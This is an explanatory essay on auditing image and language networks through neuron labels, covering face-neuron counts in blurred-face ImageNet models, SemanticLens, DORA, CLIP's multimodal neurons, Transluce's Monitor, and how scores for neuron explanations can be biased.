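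The blurred faces also contain some information. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan et al., 2025) showed that practical implementations of Gaussian blurring, the standard method, can be reversed well enough to break privacy. A classifier doesn't need to reverse the blur to detect an oval, skin-coloured shape above a pair of shoulders. ImageNet also contains many clear animal faces. Amazon's detector had mistaken some of these for human faces, including 32 in a sample of 50 gorilla photographs, but the workers removed most of the mistaken boxes.

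A stricter experiment suggests that the face neurons can be explained without faces that were missed or imperfectly blurred. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every ImageNet photograph that contained a face, using a face detector and two human raters who each looked for anything it had missed. They also excluded monkey and ape faces, cartoons and face-like artwork, then trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 photographs.

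The researchers looked for face neurons without using labels. They measured the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on photographs of faces and of 204 kinds of object. A neuron counted as face-selective if its response to faces was higher than its response to the next-best category by a statistically significant margin. Two neurons met this criterion in the network trained without faces, compared with four in an ordinary AlexNet. The researchers trained five more networks without faces, and each had one or two.

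This supports the main finding of the blurred-faces audit, since even a network trained without human faces develops neurons that prefer them. The faces of dogs and cats may have helped, because Xu and colleagues removed only the faces of primates. But counting two neurons against four makes the networks look more similar than they are. On average, the ordinary network's face neurons responded 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with only 1.29 times in the network trained without faces. The ordinary network's face neurons also responded more to upright faces than to upside-down ones, while those of the other network showed no clear difference.

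Some preference for faces may not require training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and tested the last convolutional layer on faces and other images. On average, 250 of its 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces. These numbers can't be compared with the audit's, because Baek and colleagues counted every position of a filter in the image as a separate unit, while MILAN labels the filter as a whole. The face-selective units were not concentrated in particular filters, so an untrained network might have few face neurons in MILAN's sense, or none. Still, a network that has learned nothing about faces might score above zero. An auditor could get a baseline by labelling an untrained network in the same way.

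### How labelling errors distort the count

The claim that blurring reduces the number of face neurons depends on comparing 213 with 142. That comparison is fair only if the search works equally well on both kinds of network.

Two numbers describe how well a search works. Precision, p, is the share of flagged neurons that really are face neurons. Recall, r, is the share of all face neurons that the search flags. If the search flags F neurons, then F × p of them are face neurons, and these make up a fraction r of the true total N. Therefore

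N ≈ (F × p) / r.

In the following invented example, two networks have 100 face neurons each, but the labeller does worse on the blurred network:

| | Ordinary network | Blurred network |
|---|---|---|
| True number of face neurons | 100 | 100 |
| Face neurons flagged | 72 | 48 |
| Other neurons flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Total flagged (F) | 90 | 60 |
| Precision (p) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall (r) | 0.72 | 0.48 |
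| Corrected count (F × p / r) | 100 | 100 |

An auditor who only counted matches would report that blurring had reduced the face neurons from 90 to 60, a drop of one third, as in the real audit. Inspecting every flagged neuron would remove the false matches and lower the counts to 72 and 48, which is still a drop of one third. This inspection corrects for poor precision but not for poor recall.

Recall might be lower on blurred networks. If their face neurons are as weakly selective as those that Xu and colleagues found, their exemplar sets will often mix faces with other things, and MILAN will be less likely to mention faces when describing them. MILAN also learned from neurons in networks trained on ordinary photographs, and its agreement with human descriptions differs between networks. It scored 0.28 when trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet152, for example, and 0.35 the other way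 round. The audit's ordinary and blurred networks have the same designs, so differences between designs should mostly cancel out, but an effect of blurring itself would not, and Hernandez and colleagues did not test for such an effect.

If the published totals include only confirmed face neurons, precision is 1 and the formula simplifies to N ≈ F / r. Blurring would then have had no effect on the true number if MILAN's recall was a third lower on the blurred networks, for instance 50 percent instead of 75 percent. A gap that large is plausible. Recall could also have been higher on the blurred networks, in which case the true drop would be larger than the published totals show. Poor recall can't undermine the finding that blurred networks have face neurons, because any missed neurons would only add to the 142.

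The auditor can't take p and r from MILAN's published scores, because those only measure similarity to human wording. Lily Weng Lab's *Quantitative Evaluations* reports that calling every neuron "depictions" beats all the labelling methods on this kind of comparison. Human ratings are a little more informative, and they suggest that errors are common. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks*, had online workers rate labels for two networks. MILAN's labels averaged below 3.3 out of 5, while those of a newer method, Describe-and-Dissect, averaged above 4.1. But an average over many kinds of neurons is weak evidence about face neurons, so the auditor has to measure precision and recall separately for each search.

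### What a repeat should report

Hernandez and colleagues plot the number of face neurons for each design but print only the pooled totals, which a few large networks could dominate. They also don't report how many neurons they labelled, so a reader can't tell whether face neurons are common or very rare. This omission doesn't bias the comparison, because they labelled the same neurons in both versions of each design.

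The individual counts matter because the audit has 12 pairs of networks, and neurons in the same network are not independent evidence. If the number fell in all 12 pairs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it fell in 9 and rose in 3, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven about one time in seven.

A repeat could also use better controls. The ordinary networks came from torchvision, so they may differ from the blurred ones in how they were trained as well as in the photographs. Yang and colleagues trained each design on ordinary photographs three times, with different random starting points and the same settings as the blurred version. Comparing those networks with the blurred ones would isolate the effect of blurring and show how much the count varies by chance. A repeat could include the networks trained with grey patches too. If they have as many face neurons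 as the blurred networks, the traces of a face left after blurring probably don't produce those neurons.

**Hand-checking a random sample of unflagged neurons** is the only way to estimate recall from the labels alone. Suppose the ordinary network in the example above has 4,000 labelled neurons. The search flags 90 and leaves 3,910 unflagged, and inspection confirms 72 of the 90 as face neurons. An auditor then inspects 400 of the unflagged neurons at random and finds 3 face neurons. At that rate, the search missed about 29 face neurons out of a total of about 101, so its recall is about 71 percent.

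An estimate based on 3 neurons is very imprecise. The number of missed neurons could easily be anywhere from 6 to 85. A sample of 400 from the blurred network would contain about 5 face neurons on average, and the difference between 3 and 5 could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need either a much larger sample or one with extra neurons from groups where missed faces are likely, such as those labelled "people" or "hair". The auditor then has to give these extra neurons less weight in the calculation, since they aren't typical of the rest.

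An auditor can also check for faces more simply, by showing the network photographs of faces and other objects and measuring every neuron's response, as Xu and colleagues did. This makes the labels mostly unnecessary for a single feature with plenty of example pictures. Labels are more useful when the auditor wants to look for many features, because each additional search takes almost no effort, or when there is no suitable collection of pictures.

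Whether a neuron is "selective for human faces" is often a matter of judgement, for example when 9 of its 15 exemplars show faces and the rest show dogs or balloons. An inspector who expects blurring to work may be stricter with the blurred networks, and one who hopes for a surprise may be more lenient. Hernandez and colleagues do not mention any precaution against this, such as hiding from inspectors which network they are looking at.

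Blinding the inspectors would be easy here. Both kinds of network get their exemplars from unblurred photographs, so the pictures themselves don't obviously reveal which network a neuron belongs to. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Combine the flagged neurons from all the networks with the sample of unflagged ones.
2. Remove the network names and MILAN's labels, because the word "face" above a set of pictures would influence what people see in it.
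3. Shuffle the exemplar sets and have at least two people sort each one into human faces, animal faces, a mixture, or something else.
4. Match the answers to the networks only when all the sorting is done.

The inspectors will also make mistakes. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* notes that online workers often mislabel images, and that researchers can estimate how often. An auditor could estimate the inspectors' error rate by mixing in exemplar sets with known answers, such as the top photographs for a dog-breed output neuron, and counting how many the inspectors call human.

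## Finding features that nobody thought to search for

A keyword search only finds features that the auditor already suspects. Hernandez and colleagues knew to search for "face" and "nose" because they were auditing networks trained on blurred faces. Someone checking how a classifier recognises oxen has no such hint, and probably wouldn't search the labels for "palm tree". To find unsuspected features, an auditor can compare the neurons with a list of features the network should use, pick out neurons that behave unlike the rest, look through neurons without a specific question, or start from a wrong answer and work back to the neurons that caused it.

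### Comparing neurons with a list of valid features

Listing what a network should use is often easier than listing everything it might wrongly use. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues built an auditing method around the first kind of list in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). The numbers given here come from their January 2025 preprint. According to Fraunhofer HHI, their research institute, a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that August.

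SemanticLens uses an image-text model such as CLIP to place neurons and written descriptions in the same space:

1. **Collect exemplars.** For each neuron k, take the images that activate it most (30 in most of the experiments) and crop each to the part that drives the neuron. Call this set E_k.
2. **Average them.** Turn each crop x into a vector F(x) with the image-text model, and take the mean: ϑ_k = (1/|E_k|) Σ F(x). Backgrounds that vary from picture to picture tend to cancel out, which leaves what the pictures share.
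3. **Compare the average with two lists.** The auditor writes one list of valid features and one of spurious features, and the image-text model turns each description into a vector too.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, s, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Almost any text has some similarity to almost any picture, so Dreyer and colleagues subtract the similarity of an empty description, ϑ_∅. The neuron's score for the valid list is that of its best match:

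a_k^valid = max over v in the valid list of [s(ϑ_v, ϑ_k) − s(ϑ_∅, ϑ_k)].

The score for the spurious list, a_k^spur, works the same way. A positive score means that at least one description on the list fits the neuron better than no description at all. If neither score is positive, the neuron is "unexpected" and a person should look at it.

Here is an invented example for a neuron in an ox classifier, where the empty description has a similarity of 0.20:

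| Description | List | Similarity to the neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "curved horns" | Valid | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| "hooves" | Valid | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| "cart" | Spurious | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| "palm tree" | Neither | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The neuron's valid score is −0.02 and its spurious score is −0.01, so it counts as unexpected. The auditor looks at its exemplars, sees palm trees, and adds "palm tree" to the spurious list, which raises the spurious score to 0.07. The auditor didn't have to think of palm trees beforehand.

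These scores show what a neuron responds to, but not whether it matters for recognising an ox. SemanticLens therefore gives each neuron a relevance score for each prediction. It passes the network's output for "ox" backward through the layers, giving each neuron a share according to how much it contributed. In the ResNet-50 classifier that Dreyer and colleagues audited, a single neuron could receive as much as 60.8 percent of the relevance for an ox prediction. They ignored neurons whose share never reached 2.8 percent.

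Relevance scores can also reveal a problem with a neuron that could have legitimate uses. When the researchers queried the same network for "person", one of the closest matches was a neuron for dark-skinned people. The relevance scores showed that the network used this neuron to recognise steel drums.

### Palm trees and oxen

Dreyer and colleagues began with 56 descriptions for the ox class, including "pulling carts" and "Hinduism". Some neurons relevant to the class matched none of these descriptions. Their exemplars showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which tend to accompany oxen in ImageNet. These neurons were also relevant to other classes. For example, the palm-tree neuron was relevant to swimming trunks and the watermark neuron to safes.

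The researchers then generated pictures that contained these features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores on them with its scores on real photographs of oxen. They measured the difference with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. An AUC of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With only palm trees, only a cart or only an Indian person in the picture, the AUC was above 0.98. With an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five best guesses for more than half the pictures. Several spurious features together can therefore confuse the network more than any one of them alone.

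Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with valid features for 26 other classes. In every class, some of the relevant neurons responded to something spurious or in the background, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. But the valid lists had only about 15 descriptions each, so a neuron could fail to match because the list was incomplete.

A neuron can also end up in the unexpected group for uninteresting reasons. If half its exemplars show dogs and half show cars, their average may be close to neither "dog" nor "car". Dreyer and colleagues found many such polysemantic neurons in a VGG-16 classifier, along with neurons for abstract properties like a silvery texture. An auditor of that network would have to sort through these neurons to find the features that are truly unexpected.

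The opposite error, accepting a neuron because its label sounds valid, is harder to notice. One relevant neuron in the ox classifier matched "long fur", but it drew on grass detectors in the layer below, which suggests that it responds to long-furred animals on green grass. An auditor who inspected only neurons with unexpected labels would not have looked at it.

### The melanoma audit

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG-16 network that sorts close-up photographs of skin into melanoma and "other". They used an image-text model trained on pictures of skin lesions. They took most of their valid features from the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving), and wrote them as descriptions such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". Their list of spurious features included hairs, rulers, plasters, ink marks and reddened skin.

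The audit found neurons for red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales, the three artefacts that turned out to matter most. Red skin and plasters counted strongly toward "other", while scales counted slightly more toward melanoma. A plaster beside a melanoma could therefore lead the network to miss the melanoma. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this problem, because none of the test images with plasters or red skin showed a melanoma. On those images, counting a plaster toward "other" gave the right answer.

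The researchers tried two repairs:

- **Pruning.** They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, all of which they had labelled as responding to artefacts.
- **Retraining.** They used the neurons' exemplars to find training images that contained artefacts and removed these images. Then they trained the network again, pasting artificial artefacts onto images at random.

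Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on images without artefacts. For melanoma, reported accuracy rose from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. To test whether the network still relied on the artefacts, the researchers added plasters, rulers or a red tint to clean test images. The pruned network was almost as sensitive to them as before, and a red tint still reduced its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20 percent. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to all three artefacts.

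The labelled neurons were more useful for finding bad training data than for choosing which neurons to remove. The remaining 472 neurons presumably carried enough information about the artefacts to affect the result.

The effect of the red tint is puzzling. The relevance scores linked red skin to "other", so adding red should have made the network more likely to classify images without melanoma correctly. One possible explanation is that the tint also covered the lesion, and the researchers list a mixture of red and black within a lesion as a sign of melanoma. If so, the test partly measured sensitivity to the lesion's colour as well as to reddened skin.

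The melanoma audit is a more important application than the ox audit, but a weaker example of finding the unexpected. Earlier studies had reported these artefacts, which is why they were on the spurious list. SemanticLens located them in this network and showed which answer each one favoured.

### Looking for neurons unlike the rest

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) looks for neurons that behave differently from most others in their layer, so it doesn't need a list of features to search for. Bykov, Deb and colleagues assumed that a neuron for something foreign to the task, such as a watermark, would differ in this way. A person then works out what the neurons detect.

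Activation maximization doesn't need any photographs. For each neuron, it starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the neuron's activation, until the result shows roughly what the neuron responds to. This helps when the probing dataset lacks the relevant feature. For example, one neuron in CLIP responds to Star Wars, but ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate it most are misleading, while the generated image shows the Star Wars theme.

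DORA then feeds the images made for neuron i back into the network and records the average activation of every neuron in the layer. This gives a vector r_i with one entry per neuron. The distance between two neurons is

d(i, j) = √[(1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2].

The distance between two neurons is 0 if the images made for them produce the same pattern of activations across the layer, and about 0.71 if the patterns are unrelated. An outlier-detection algorithm then compares how crowded the space is around each neuron with how crowded it is around the neuron's 20 nearest neighbours. A person inspects the most isolated neurons, usually 1 percent of the layer.

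Bykov and colleagues applied this method to three widely used ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet18, about five of the 512 neurons in one layer were outliers. The images generated for one of them, neuron 154, contained shapes resembling Chinese characters. To check, the researchers overlaid random Chinese characters on copies of ordinary photographs. Neuron 154 distinguished the copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest of any neuron in the layer, and its nearest neighbours also did well.

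ImageNet has no class for Chinese text, but some of its photographs carry Chinese watermarks. When Bykov and colleagues ran the images generated for this group of neurons through the network, its most common answers included "carton", "broom" and "apron". Earlier research had linked Chinese watermarks to cartons, so the neurons probably affect the network's answers.

Four of the 13 outliers in MobileNetV2 and 1 of the 10 in DenseNet121 looked like detectors of Chinese characters. The researchers also found a neuron for Latin text in DenseNet121, but only after raising the share of flagged neurons from 1 to 3.5 percent, and there is no obvious point at which to stop raising it.

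The DenseNet121 detectors also remained after further training. When Bykov and colleagues finetuned the whole network on chest X-rays, the Latin-text neuron's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. A medical classifier built on a standard pretrained network may therefore contain a watermark detector learned from non-medical photographs.

Neurons that are unexpectedly close together can also be a clue to a feature nobody thought to search for. In the output layer of ResNet18, the neurons for "broom" and "safe" activate strongly on some of the same photographs. The two objects look nothing alike, but those photographs all have watermarks.

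DORA's main weakness is its assumption that neurons for spurious features are unusual, which fails when a network has many neurons for the same spurious feature. Hernandez and colleagues' network trained on captioned photographs had 300 text-related neurons out of 1,024, and an outlier search might well have missed most of them. DORA can also flag neurons that are unusual but harmless. In CLIP, the strongest of six outliers responded to white backgrounds, which might be a shortcut in some tasks, but the other five seemed to detect things that were merely rare.

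It is hard to say how reliable the search is in general. Bykov and colleagues tested it on a network trained to recognise 200 kinds of ordinary image and 10 handwritten digits, where the 10 output neurons for digits should stand out. A version of the search close to the one they used on the ImageNet classifiers separated these neurons from the others with an AUC of 0.87. That is good but not impressive, given how little digits resemble photographs.

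### Reading neurons without a question in mind

The oldest approach is to look at many neurons. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) did this with the image half of CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. For each neuron, they looked at the photographs that activated it most and at images generated to activate it. They also turned English words into pictures and checked which words the neuron responded to.

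One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to pictures of the word "spider". An auditor who saw only the photographs might have concluded that it detected spiders and costumes. A comparable neuron in an older image classifier detected people in general. It responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

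If the same neuron responds to an object and to its name, writing the name on a different object might fool the model. The researchers confirmed this. In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. Handwritten labels in real photographs often worked too, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*.

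It is unclear how much inspecting neurons contributed to this prediction. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The article's notes on contributions don't attribute that discovery to neuron inspection. But the neurons did help the researchers choose which text to add to images. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it.

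Researchers inspecting neurons also found associations that few auditors would have thought to search for. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues checked a similar association between terrorism and Islam by comparing the activations of the whole layer, rather than a single neuron, on pictures of different words. Among words that didn't contain "terror", "Muslims" produced the activations closest to those for "Terrorist".

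People can also examine a neuron's weaker responses. For a neuron associated with Africa, the researchers labelled more than 400 images from across its range of activation, without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium responses, which were much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. SemanticLens would have averaged only the strongest responses, so an auditor using it might have mistaken the neuron for a harmless flag detector.

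People's knowledge affects what they notice. CLIP had three neurons for different parts of Africa, and Goh and colleagues said they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between them. They could interpret 76 percent of a random sample of 50 neurons. Another 18 percent responded to several unrelated things, and 6 percent made no sense to them.

A network may encode some information without a dedicated neuron for it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that their own photographs had been taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. They looked hard for a San Francisco neuron but couldn't find one.

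### Starting from a wrong answer

Reading neurons one by one is much less practical for language models, which have far more of them. When a model gives a strange answer, Transluce's Monitor narrows the search to neurons that were active or influential at that moment. It groups them by label, using the labels that Choi and colleagues produced for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The user can then suppress a group and see whether the answer changes.

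Transluce demonstrated this with a well-known mistake, in which the model said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The neurons that Monitor retrieved included groups related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, which few people would have thought to search for when explaining an arithmetic mistake. Suppressing such neurons led the model to answer correctly. Judging by the labels, the model may have read the numbers as dates or verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.8 in both cases.

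A user described a similar case in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter on the forum LessWrong. The model answered zero when asked how many times the letter r appears in "berry". Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed these neurons, the model correctly answered two.

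The 9.8 case is weaker evidence than it looks. The question has only two plausible answers, so anything that disturbs the model enough to change its wrong answer will probably produce the right one. Suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons would show whether the effect was specific to the neurons about dates and verses. The letter-counting case is slightly better evidence, because the model could have switched to another wrong number, but it is a single anecdote.

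The labels may also mislead, since they are based on each neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues warn that the neurons with the most influence on an answer are sometimes active at lower levels. When only moderately active, a neuron labelled "September 11 attacks" might respond to dates in general, or to numbers separated by a full stop. Suppressing it could then correct the answer even though the label is a wrong explanation of the error.

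### What each approach requires and overlooks

| Approach | What the auditor must supply | What it can still overlook |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | Lists of features, images, and an image-text model that knows the subject | Neurons that match a valid feature but also depend on something else |
| DORA | The network and a cutoff for outliers | Spurious features that many neurons share |
| Reading neurons | Time and knowledge of the subject | Anything the reader doesn't recognise |
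| Monitor | A wrong answer and labelled neurons | Flaws that have not yet caused a noticeable mistake |

The melanoma classifier is a good case for comparing them. Suppose its auditor had never heard that plasters could be a problem.

With SemanticLens, the plaster neuron might not match anything on the lists. The auditor would then see plasters in the neuron's exemplars and recognise the problem at once. But one of the medical descriptions could fit the neuron slightly better than the empty description, in which case the neuron would pass as valid.

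DORA would flag about 5 of the layer's 512 neurons, so it would miss at least 35 of the 40 that Dreyer and colleagues labelled as responding to artefacts. That might not matter much, because one flagged neuron that recognisably responds to plasters would be enough to make the auditor look for more. The greater risk is that artefact neurons are too common in this network for any of them to stand out.

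Reading all 512 neurons at a minute each would take about eight and a half hours, which is reasonable for auditing a medical device. The auditor would easily recognise plasters and rulers, but might need a dermatologist to say whether red skin is a legitimate sign.

An approach like Monitor's would need a melanoma that the network had missed because of a plaster. The test set had no melanomas with plasters, so the network might well have first made this mistake when diagnosing a patient.

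The comparison has a different result for a language model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even an outlier search that flagged 1 percent of the neurons would leave almost 4,600 to inspect. Lists of valid features are also harder to write for a model that answers questions on many subjects than for one that recognises oxen. Wrong answers are easy to find, and starting from one narrows the search to the neurons involved in that response.

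## How automated scores judge a label

Searching, counting and grouping neurons all depend on labels, and many labels are wrong. To score a label, researchers use it to predict the neuron's activations and compare the predictions with the real ones. Choi and colleagues used this kind of label score to pick the best candidate label for each Llama neuron, and an auditor could use one to decide which labels to trust. But several popular scores favour labels that are too general, and others favour labels that are too specific.

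### Comparing activations with predictions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that almost all scoring methods compare the same two lists of numbers. The first list, a, contains the neuron's activation on each of the n inputs in the probing dataset. The second, c, records whether the labelled concept is present in each of those inputs:

a_i = f(x_i) and c_i = P(the label applies to x_i).

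If the label is "dog", c_i is 1 for a photograph with a dog and 0 for one without. If several people judged the photograph, c_i can be the fraction who saw a dog. The second list is the label's prediction, since a neuron correctly labelled "dog" should activate on photographs where c_i is high.

Scoring a label requires deciding which inputs it applies to. Network Dissection used existing annotations, OpenAI used GPT-4, and other researchers have asked people or generated new inputs to fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a label on inputs the labeller didn't see, because it could otherwise score well by describing coincidences in the examples it was based on.

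Some scores use only a yes or no for each input. Let A be the set of inputs that activate the neuron strongly, for example the top 5 percent, and C the set of inputs to which the label applies.

- **Recall** is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept: |A ∩ C| / |A|.
- **Precision** is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron: |A ∩ C| / |C|.
- **IoU** is the overlap from Network Dissection: |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.
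- **Correlation** uses the full lists: Σ(a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (n σ_a σ_c), where ā and c̄ are the averages and σ_a and σ_c the standard deviations. It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
- **AUC** is the probability that a random activating input has a higher c than a random non-activating one, counting ties as half: P(c_i > c_j) + ½ P(c_i = c_j), with i in A and j outside it.

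Three other scores are closely related to these. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff for c varies.

These definitions treat the neuron's activations as the truth and the label as the prediction. Some researchers do the reverse, which swaps precision and recall. For example, Zhou and colleagues reported as precision what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall. In this section, both terms describe how well one label matches one neuron, whereas in the blurred-faces audit they described how well a search finds neurons.

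Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron that activates only on pets. The probing dataset has six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the first three.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

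"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three activating photographs show animals. "Dog" gets perfect precision because both dogs activate the neuron. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than every other label.

Recall never falls when a label becomes broader, because adding inputs to C cannot reduce its overlap with A, and A stays the same. The label "thing" would have perfect recall for every neuron in the network because it applies to every input.

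### Deleting labels and adding false ones

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks for scores. Both start with the best available label for a neuron and that label's list c. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the positive entries in c, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra labels test adds false positive entries at random until c has twice as many positive entries, which imitates a label that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. To pass, it has to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of neurons.

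That is easy with six photographs but harder when the concept is rare. In this invented example, a neuron activates on 100 of 100,000 photographs:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the positives deleted | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100 false positives added | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.9995 |

Half of the photographs that fit the label in the last row don't activate the neuron, but AUC hardly changes. Only 100 of the 99,900 non-activating photographs fit the label, so a random one almost never does. Ordinary accuracy has the same problem. It would be 99.9 percent for this label, because nearly every photograph neither activates the neuron nor fits the label.

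Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 clearly passed the tests. Adding false labels lowered correlation for 99.9 percent of the real neurons and AUC for 59 percent, but did not lower recall for any of them. Precision and the difference between a neuron's average activation on inputs with and without the concept both failed the missing labels test.

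MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use a kind of formula that rewards fit and penalises common descriptions. This kind of formula gave mixed results. It passes the extra labels test only if the penalty λ is large enough, and MILAN's λ is small.

Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of classifiers. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and F1 and 0.67 for recall. Cosine similarity came second but is a riskier choice, because adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes it a lot. Most of these neurons were in the final layer, so the ranking of scores might differ for hidden neurons.

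### How biased scores distort a count

Any score based only on the inputs that activate a neuron most is a form of recall. This includes the common practice of showing people those inputs and asking whether the label fits.

Suppose 14 of a neuron's 15 exemplars show dogs and one shows a fox. "Animal" then has a recall of 1 and "dog" a recall of 0.93, so a labeller that maximises recall will choose "animal", even if cats, horses and birds never activate the neuron. If the network has 40 such neurons and 10 that respond to animals in general, an auditor will count 50 animal detectors and no dog detectors. Inspecting the 50 neurons might reveal the mistake, but an auditor who searched the labels for "dog" would find no neurons to inspect.

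Recall's bias towards broad labels is a serious problem for audits, because spurious features are often specific. The ImageNet classifier that Dreyer and colleagues audited used a neuron for dark-skinned people to recognise steel drums. By recall, "person" can't score lower than "dark-skinned person" for this neuron, because every picture that fits the second label also fits the first. But "person" leaves out skin colour, which is the detail that matters to the auditor.

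Scores based on generated inputs, like the pictures that Zaigrajew and colleagues used to test LINE, tend to have the opposite bias, because they work like precision. If a neuron responds to dog faces and cupcakes, the label "dog faces" would score well because pictures of dog faces activate the neuron. A search of the labels for "cupcakes" would then miss it.

An auditor could use natural inputs to measure recall and generated inputs to measure precision. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this partly because it takes less work than checking every input in a large dataset for the concept.

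### Predicting activations word by word

In 2023, OpenAI introduced simulation scoring for its labels of GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4 uses a neuron's label to predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token in a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all the tokens in ten passages, five from among the neuron's most activating passages and five random.

The method is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, scores its explanations this way, as Choi and colleagues did for Llama.

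OpenAI found over 1,000 GPT-2 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but described most of them as "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues labelled randomly chosen neurons with GPT-4 and scored the labels with a version of GPT-3.5. The average score was about 0.12.

Correlation passed both sanity checks, but only when the inputs were a representative sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues chose half the inputs from those that activated a neuron most strongly and half at random, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60 percent of real neurons. Oversampling the strongest activations makes the score behave more like recall. Researchers oversample because a rarely active neuron might not activate at all in a small random sample, and running GPT-4 on a large one is expensive. An auditor can correct for the oversampling by giving each randomly chosen input more weight, since it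 represents many more inputs in the dataset than one chosen for its strong activation.

Mixing top and random passages also makes it possible to score well without predicting individual words. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 of OpenAI's neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. Predicting 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 for every other token would have scored 0.23. GPT-4 wasn't told which passages were the top ones, so it couldn't have used this rule directly. But a vague label that lets a model recognise the top passages could get a similar score without identifying which words activate the neuron.

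### Well-scored labels that are wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues give a simple example of how a wrong label can get a perfect simulation score. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The score is based on the five passages that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. Its prediction would be wrong on "2001", but if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is only about 0.5 percent. The label will almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it describes doesn't activate the neuron.

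To find such errors, the researchers had to look for them deliberately. They took 300 of OpenAI's labels with scores of at least 0.8 and tested each in two ways:

1. **Does everything that fits the label activate the neuron?** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. The researchers then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL.
2. **Does everything that activates the neuron fit the label?** The researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label.

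Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, which gave an F1 of 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The labels still carried some information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. But the tested labels were among the best-scoring 0.6 percent of all the labels. Within this group, simulation score and F1 were barely correlated (−0.1), which is less surprising given that all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1.

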